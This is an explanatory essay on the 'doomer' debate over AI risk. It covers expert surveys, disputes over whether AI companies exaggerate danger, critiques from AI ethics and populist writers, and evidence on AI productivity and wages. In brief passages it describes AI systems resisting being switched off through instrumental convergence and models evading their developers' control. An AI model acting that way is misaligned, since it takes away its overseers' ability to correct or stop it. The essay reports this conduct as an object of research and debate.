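Sun makes an exception for technical safety research, which she thinks is well funded and respected. She says most people who make models more powerful also want them to behave as intended, partly because customers won't buy models that don't. Hinton's support also helps. She worries more about journalism, policy and academia, where pay is lower than at the labs and colleagues may also ridicule belief in existential risk. Journalists and policy advocates can't escape the problem by joining a lab, because readers and officials would then see them as company spokespeople. Yet Sun ended the interview by calling this a great time to work on AI's effects on society, because politicians want ideas and donors have more money than they can find organizations to fund.

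Hiring records would be a better test. Researchers could count applications to safety teams and to other teams at the same labs before and after the insult spread in 2023, adjusting for changes in pay and the number of openings. They could also compare students who often hear the word with similar students who rarely do. Sun offers no such figures.

The limited survey evidence suggests that AI experts still respect technical safety work. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 17 percent of AI experts agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Engineers and researchers in industry rejected the idea more firmly than academics did. However, these findings don't show how many people want to work in the field.

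Some researchers were also reluctant to speak before the insult became common. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The center explained that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it had kept the statement short to make this easier. The label may therefore not be the only reason researchers stay silent today.

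### Are the warnings a corporate plot?

Sun meets a related suspicion when she writes about what AI can do. Her editors almost always ask whether the claims are just marketing. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of the charge that AI companies warn of disaster for their own benefit:

- They want customers to think that a product dangerous enough to kill everyone must also be good at office work.
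- They want to draw attention away from the harm AI does now.
- They want governments to let only a few large companies build AI, as the "bootleggers" do in Andreessen's version of the story.

Alexander, who has long taken AI risk seriously, calls all three theories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

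Many of the people he cites had no AI product to sell, or gave up money to speak. Bengio had not worked for a major AI company when he turned to activism in 2023. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit research group. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares.

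Alexander also counts Hinton among the unaffiliated experts, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023, so he belongs with those who left. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

Coxon's account contradicts the idea that executives exaggerate to impress customers. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He is one witness, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

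### What the researcher surveys can show

Alexander cites a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Alexander says most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

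AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveyed 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains the method using figures from the 2023 survey and says the surveys in other years were very similar. In 2023 the project wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at any of six conferences and journals. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The project paid participants and sent reminders to encourage replies, and it received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15 percent.

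Eighty-five percent of the researchers did not take part, so the results would overstate concern if worried people were more willing to answer. Grace tested for this by looking at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. The medians for industry and academia were also at least 5 percent, which supports Alexander's comparison between company staff and outsiders. Few people can have quit out of annoyance at the extinction questions, since 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the last page.

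The bias could be larger in 2024. If AI Impacts wrote to as many people as in the previous year, only about 8 percent of them replied (1,580 ÷ 20,000). Depending on how the 2023 survey worded the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 2024 figure, "more than half," is only slightly above the top of that range.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rival survey with calmer results. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them to put a probability on extinction, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"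 Only 3 percent named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or jobs (7 percent). Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87 percent thought the benefits were greater or about equal.

Grace considers this survey weaker than her own because its response rate was 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analyzed are about 4 percent of the invitations.

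Both results could still be accurate. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the coming decades may worry more about fraud this year, and someone asked for a single worry can't list both. O'Donovan and colleagues also put worries about alignment and control in a separate category, which accounted for another 4 percent. Together, the surveys show that many researchers outside the companies see a serious risk, but not that they are "just as concerned" as Dario Amodei, who has made the risk a central theme of his public life.

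Alexander expects that a survey today would find more concern than in 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, although that question measured views on policy, not estimates of probability.

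### Old beliefs and present interests

Alexander shows that the warnings came before the companies by citing a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated how to deal with the danger from superintelligence. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in technology.

By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI and worried that competing developers would neglect safety. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as the company's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to executives that AI labs could form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. The slowdown Amodei proposed in September 2026 resembles that earlier plan, so he probably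 did not invent it for Anthropic's benefit.

Warning of extinction would also be a poor way to keep out competitors, because a company that tells the public its product may kill everyone can't control how frightened politicians respond. They might require licenses that keep out small competitors, but they might also ban the product. Bernie Sanders's bill would pause advanced development at every company, including Anthropic. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors could lobby for expensive paperwork without mentioning extinction.

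These arguments make it very unlikely that the companies made up the danger. But a sincere belief can still serve an interest, so Alexander's reply doesn't refute Bruce Yandle's point about Baptists and bootleggers. Now that Amodei has an AI company to protect, he could hold the same view of the danger as he did in 2013, when he had none, and still be drawn, perhaps without noticing, to rules that Anthropic can afford to follow but a start-up can't.

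Sun says recruitment is another commercial motive. An executive who cares little about safety may pretend to care a lot, because many of the best researchers do and won't join a company that ignores it. She says Google made promises about an ethics board and military uses of AI when it was acquiring the AI lab DeepMind. This motive is a reason to doubt some executives' promises, but the pretense works only because the researchers they want to hire sincerely care about safety.

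Alexander's essay also responds to suspicions about companies, whereas Sacks, in using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", mainly accuses donors. Christiano and Kokotajlo gave up their jobs at OpenAI, but both later started nonprofits. Someone who distrusts the donors behind AI safety work won't be reassured by that.

### Where the two sides disagree

Field looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement between the two camps. If doomers were simply gloomy people, the camps should differ mostly in temperament or in how much risk they accept. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," on a five-point agreement scale. They also reported how well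 they knew various technical ideas.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool that its owners can control. They tend to think AI systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off, and they favor building AGI sooner. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster is a blunt version of this view. People in the second cluster expect advanced AI to act more like an agent, with drives such as self-preservation.

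Respondents who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. Only 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. For example, a system can't complete most tasks if someone switches it off, so it may resist being switched off even without a survival instinct.

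Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The links are also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Participants' opinions barely changed after they read a short text, which in most cases warned about technology. The small sample and the 10 percent response rate are further reasons for caution.

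Many of the experts would be hard to sort into doomers and their opponents. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

A second study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), examined arguments people made in public. The paper, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. AI models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these by type. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. Human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers.

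The researchers paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 percent of them, the two conclusions were incompatible. They then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else, and compared how often each type of root disagreement occurred with how often the speakers used premises of that type.

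| What the speakers disagree about | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts: what is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values: what is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Causes and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and each is more common among them than in the arguments as a whole. Values play a minor part, as in the disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence impossible to control permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure.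 LeCun expects well-behaved AI systems to contain the bad ones, but Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

People often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could miss disagreements about them. Koçak and colleagues tried to correct for this by having the models infer the premises speakers took for granted. They also point to an earlier project in which experts with opposing views spent months discussing AI risk. That project also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal beliefs. However, guests on one podcast may argue more carefully than people on social media, and their public arguments may differ from their private reasons.

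If the finding holds more widely, it is a strong argument against the label. New evidence can change a forecast, and experiments can test some causal beliefs, for instance by checking whether AI systems try to avoid being switched off. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements of this kind may "harden into conflicts of identity and value", which are much more difficult to settle. They did not measure whether words such as "doomer" contribute to this, but someone who treats a forecast as a character flaw has little reason to ask what evidence would change it.

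### When the word fits

The best defense of the word "doomer" is that it accurately describes what some of its targets expect. Field notes that Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Alexander gives Kokotajlo's estimate as about 80 percent.

Some people also choose the word for themselves, as Liron Shapira did. It can be a neutral description, as when Koçak and colleagues use "doomers" as the opposite of AI "boomers". People need some name for the belief that catastrophe is the likely outcome. "Safety advocate" is politer but less precise, since it covers both Yampolskiy and an engineer who thinks better testing will solve the problem.

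If "doomer" meant only someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, it would apply to Yampolskiy, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Irving would be a borderline case, because he puts the risk from smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The word would not apply to Hinton, going by the estimate he gives after considering other people's views, to the typical researcher in the 2023 survey, or to people whose main fear is losing their jobs.

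## Critics who reject both camps

Accelerationists and safety advocates both judge policy largely by what very powerful AI might do, though they disagree about what that is. Other critics reject this starting point. AI ethics researchers study systems already in use and want governments to deal with the harm those systems cause. Anti-monopoly writers and AI populists object mainly to the wealth and power that AI companies are gathering, regardless of how dangerous the technology itself is. Fight for the Future also distrusts the companies but takes their warnings seriously.

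### Harm that AI does now

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until she left in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, sees the talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

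AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people, takes long-term risks seriously, according to Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. But they object to longtermism, which they describe as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions today. If the future could hold a trillion people, for example, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, and hardly any harm to people alive now could outweigh that. Müller and Spielkamp answer that probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal judgments, unlike the odds of a coin flip, and that nobody should trade human rights against them. They also suspect that this kind of calculation favors dangers that are easy to model. Rights violations could weaken democracy until a society can no longer cooperate in a crisis,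 which might be as deadly as misaligned AI but is harder to quantify.

This is a good objection to longtermism, but many warnings about AI don't depend on longtermism. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade implies over 800 million expected deaths among people already alive (0.1 × 8 billion). The complaint that his estimate is only a personal judgment still applies.

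Müller and Spielkamp treat the people who expect AI to save humanity and those who expect it to destroy humanity as two extremes. They criticize longtermism and effective altruism by name, but they don't call anyone a doomer.

### Who writes the rules

AI populism has supporters on the left and the right. The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026) describes a Washington conference where Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, gave keynote speeches demanding a stop to AI. Both attacked the "corporate oligarchs" behind it. They also warned of danger to jobs and to the human species, which shows that AI populism and fear of extinction can overlap.

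Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, is more suspicious of the warnings. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accuses AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. He concedes that the technology is improving and that some dangerous incidents have happened, but he thinks it is more dangerous to let the companies decide how governments treat them.

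Stoller calls the safety movement "AI Doomers" and links it to effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried, much as David Sacks does. But Sacks thinks doomers want to handicap the AI industry, while Stoller expects the stock market debut to produce "AI doomer billionaires". The charge that executives engineered the panic is weak for the reasons Scott Alexander gives, but Stoller's main point doesn't depend on it.

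David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks the insiders are sincere, but in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) he warns others not to accept a claim "just because *they* believe *it*". He calls them "Rationalists", after the online community around LessWrong, which he compares to a cult. He says practically all AI safety people belong to that community and want the industry to regulate itself, or at least to write agreements that governments then adopt.

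That description leaves out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who came to their views after long academic careers. It also leaves out Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the community, who wants governments to ban advanced AI. It fits Dario Amodei better. FINRA, the regulator he proposed as a model, is a private body funded by brokerage firms and supervised by the government.

Karpf also asks which government would regulate AI, since he trusts nobody in the Trump administration to do it. He would slow the industry by opposing new data centers, and he expects a financial crash to weaken the companies.

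Critics on the left also make the capture charge, but they fear rules too weak to constrain large companies much, whereas Marc Andreessen fears rules too expensive for start-ups to follow. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, applies the charge to a federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026, and calls the bill "a bad joke". The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Job losses and biased hiring software would therefore fall outside the bill, however much harm they did.

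Some people who share Amodei's fears have also accused him of asking for too little. When he still wanted transparency rules first and binding rules later, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out that California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even a light transparency law. It argued that if Amodei was right about how soon the danger would arrive, there would be no time to pass binding rules afterward.

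Fight for the Future shares Andreessen's worry about small developers, but the group's Evan Greer wants Congress to act without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. She also wants it to listen to independent experts and the communities AI affects most. The group puts "doomerism" in quotation marks. Greer broadens the idea of existential risk, calling unregulated AI an existential threat to "human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself".

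Some populists want an alliance with safety advocates. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026), a LessWrong post by themayadecline, an organizer who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, argues that AI safety is a fight against corporate power. It argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk will also reduce profits, so safety advocates shouldn't expect Anthropic or OpenAI to be on their side when it matters.

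### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from press articles so that they could check each step. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The argument's first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
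- Companies steer that discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist later.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

Philosopher Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They think ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They also argue that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing dangers down, as tobacco companies did, and that attention to one danger can increase attention to another. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, likewise asks why people shouldn't care about both. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data could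 reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited all of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

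One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

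The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
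| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted here for the number of tests. Only one rating fell, and the drop narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show the effect of months of such coverage.

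### What legislators spend their time on

A reader can become more worried about two things at once, but a Senate committee can't spend the same afternoon on both superintelligence and hiring software. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, donors and their own staff, so their priorities could change even if the public's did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI that seems human, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling whether funding or regulators' attention is diverted.

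As an example of how such influence might work, Müller and Spielkamp cite Max Katz, who was placed in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022 by a fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. In 2024 the four senators called for analysis of how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). But showing distraction would require evidence that Katz influenced that request and that it displaced other work.

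Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Two of them dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. Witnesses and senators did discuss superhuman AI, but Leach found that attention shifted away from present harms mainly because of three other ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America must lead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away but still dismissed a pause because he didn't think one would happen. Leach looked for recurring ideas and did not measure how much time the hearings spent on extinction.

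In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analyzed reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison did. Discrimination appeared in 61 percent of the reports, and misinformation and privacy in 44 percent each. The committees also discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, so any distraction from present harms more likely came from the promise of growth and better services than from fear of AI pursuing its own goals.

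State laws follow a similar pattern. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 new state AI laws that year, and only two, in California and New York, were frontier safety laws. Illinois became the third state with such a law in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also found growing scrutiny of frontier models that year, alongside many bills on chatbots, health and pricing. The number of laws is only a rough guide to legislatures' attention, because one hard-fought safety bill can take more time than a dozen minor ones. A better test would compare the hearing hours and staff that legislatures gave each subject before and after 2023.

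### Did safety advocates speed up the race?

Another criticism is that people who feared AI helped build the companies now racing to develop it. Merchant (2026) notes in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* that fear of extinction was "ostensibly" why Elon Musk bankrolled OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Amodei and other OpenAI staff then left to found Anthropic, which promised to be more careful. Jaan Tallinn, one of the main donors to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested.

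At OpenAI, Amodei wanted the labs to cooperate instead of racing, but Alexander writes that a pro-business faction led by Greg Brockman usually defeated Amodei's. The dispute eventually produced a second company that competed with OpenAI. Karpf suggests that sincere fear can lead to this kind of competition because each leader persuades himself that humanity's fate depends on his own company winning the race.

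Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for the leading developers to include some who care about safety, because they can study the most capable models and show competitors that precautions are practical. Some of the history supports this. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the year before OpenAI began, so a well-funded company was already pursuing AGI. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was also much larger than Open Philanthropy's grant, although early money can matter more because it keeps a young organization running.

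The reply depends on the belief that nobody can stop AI. Leach criticizes the senators for this belief, and AlgorithmWatch criticizes the industry for it. The reply also becomes less convincing each time a founder uses it to justify another company. People worried about safety clearly helped create two of the strongest competitors. Nobody knows how much later today's models would have arrived without them, or how much less careful the models' developers would have been.

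### Questions the two camps leave out

The debate between doomers and accelerationists leaves out whether governments can enforce any rules they adopt. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the press's interest in doomsday misdirects attention from a deadlier problem, which is that "our public interest regulators no longer function". A disclosure law does little if nobody at the agency receiving the reports can check them.

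Ownership also gets little attention. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents authors suing AI companies, argues that AI could do great damage while working exactly as its makers intend. He argues that it will concentrate capital further and gradually weaken democracy, perhaps irreversibly, even if most people become better off for a while. Safety tests look for models that malfunction or help criminals, so they would not detect this kind of harm. Faster development could bring the harm sooner, and a pause would only postpone it unless governments used the time to change who owns AI and who shares in the profits.

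## Would slowing AI cost workers the gains from higher productivity?

Accelerationists have an answer for critics who ask what ordinary people will get out of AI. They expect it to raise wages, so anyone who slows it down would be costing workers money. The argument has three premises:

1. AI raises output per hour of work, which economists call labor productivity.
2. Pay rises when output per hour rises.
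3. Regulation delays AI.

If all three are true, regulation costs workers something. How much depends on how large the productivity gain is, how much of it reaches their pay, and how long a particular rule would delay it.

### What the administration tells workers

Vice President JD Vance made this argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. According to the transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He said AI would "make people more productive" and was "not going to replace human beings". The Daily Signal quoted him as saying that greater productivity should bring workers "higher wages, better benefits, and safer, more prosperous communities". He dismissed the alternative as "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times,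 2025).

A month later, Vance spoke at the American Dynamism Summit, run by Marc Andreessen's firm a16z. He opened his *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025) by thanking "Ben and Marc", the firm's founders. According to The Blaze, he said technology "should be something that enhances rather than supplants the value of labor". This is a weaker claim than his prediction in Paris that AI would not replace people, because "should" leaves open the possibility that it will unless somebody prevents it.

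Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cited history to support the third premise. "Stagnation was a choice," he said in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), blaming the regulations of the 1970s for making it harder and harder to build. His example, energy, shows how rules could slow an industry, but it doesn't show that any proposed AI rule would slow AI.

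Many workers fear that AI will take their jobs before it raises their pay. Economists have long answered such fears by citing the lump-of-labor fallacy, as Andreessen did in 2023. The fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Suppose AI lets an accountant prepare twice as many tax returns. The price of a return falls, and some people who used to do their own taxes hire the accountant. Existing clients spend what they save on restaurant meals or home repairs, which creates work for other people.

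This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that automation must reduce the total number of jobs. But the accountant's assistant may not get one of the new jobs, or may be paid less in it. The reply also depends on people staying better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new work. That has been true with earlier machines, but AGI would by definition be able to do the new jobs too.

### Does AI raise output per hour?

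Most early experiments on programmers found large gains. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reviewed several of them. In one, developers who used AI to write a very basic web server were 56 percent faster. Another experiment with set coding tasks found a 21 percent speedup. Studies of programmers' ordinary work found increases of 14 to 51 percent in measures such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Inexperienced workers tended to gain the most, and some research outside software also found substantial gains.

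Becker and colleagues doubted that these results would apply to experienced programmers doing their usual jobs. A basic web server is a textbook exercise, and AI models were probably trained on many examples of it. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, because AI can write a longer program that does the same thing.

They therefore ran a randomized trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect. The developers had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, that took about two hours each on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

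Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists who read the study's design had predicted a saving of 39 percent.

The developers in the trial already knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had demanding quality standards. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models. The trial therefore can't prove that AI does not help programmers, though people have often cited it as proof.

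METR (2026) started a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. A negative number in this table means that AI saved time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

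An 18 percent time saving would let a developer finish about 22 percent more tasks per hour (1 ÷ 0.82). However, both later confidence intervals (the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well) include zero. METR considers the figures very weak evidence for the size of the change.

The true saving was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the tasks and developers for which AI was most useful. Many developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it, and one finished no tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who expected AI to save them a lot of time.

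Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people judging their own productivity, which the developers in the first trial did badly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap arises partly because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard adds very little value if nobody needed it.

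METR's staff, who know how badly people judge these effects, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

One programmer's productivity gain can also create extra work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output.

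AI companies may be gaining far more from AI than other employers are. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

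The first premise is probably true for many programmers by now, though nobody has a reliable figure for the average gain. Most workers are not programmers, and a large gain in one occupation can add little to the country's overall productivity.

### What the national productivity figures can show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives 3.6 percent for the same quarter because it uses growth since the previous quarter, converted to a yearly rate. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3 percent.

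The bureau's figures do not separate AI from other causes of higher output per hour, such as companies buying better machinery or low-productivity businesses closing. A real effect of AI would also be hard to see. If businesses producing a quarter of the country's output used AI, and it raised their output per hour by 4 percent over two years, national productivity would grow by an extra half a percentage point a year. That is a lot over a decade, but much less than the difference between the two figures for the third quarter.

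Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cites a Census Bureau survey in which 25.0 percent of American workplaces used AI in some part of their business. The share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Lichtenberg concludes that for now AI looks more like "a capital expenditure boom than a productivity revolution", since companies are spending on data centers faster than they are replacing people.

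The political writer Richard Hanania looked for an effect of AI on global economic growth and found none. Growth averaged 3.2 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 2.9 percent from 2023 to 2025, according to the World Bank figures he used. But AI could have raised growth slightly while something else reduced it, and the comparison doesn't cover the models released in 2026.

### Does higher output raise pay?

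Average hourly pay, including benefits, equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share, the fraction of output that goes to workers. (Pay is measured here at the prices of the goods and services that businesses sell.) If output per hour rises by 2 percent and labor's share stays the same, pay rises by 2 percent. But if labor's share falls from 54 to 53 percent, pay rises by only 0.1 percent (1.02 × 53 ÷ 54 = 1.001). Vance's promise of higher wages therefore depends on labor's share not falling too much.

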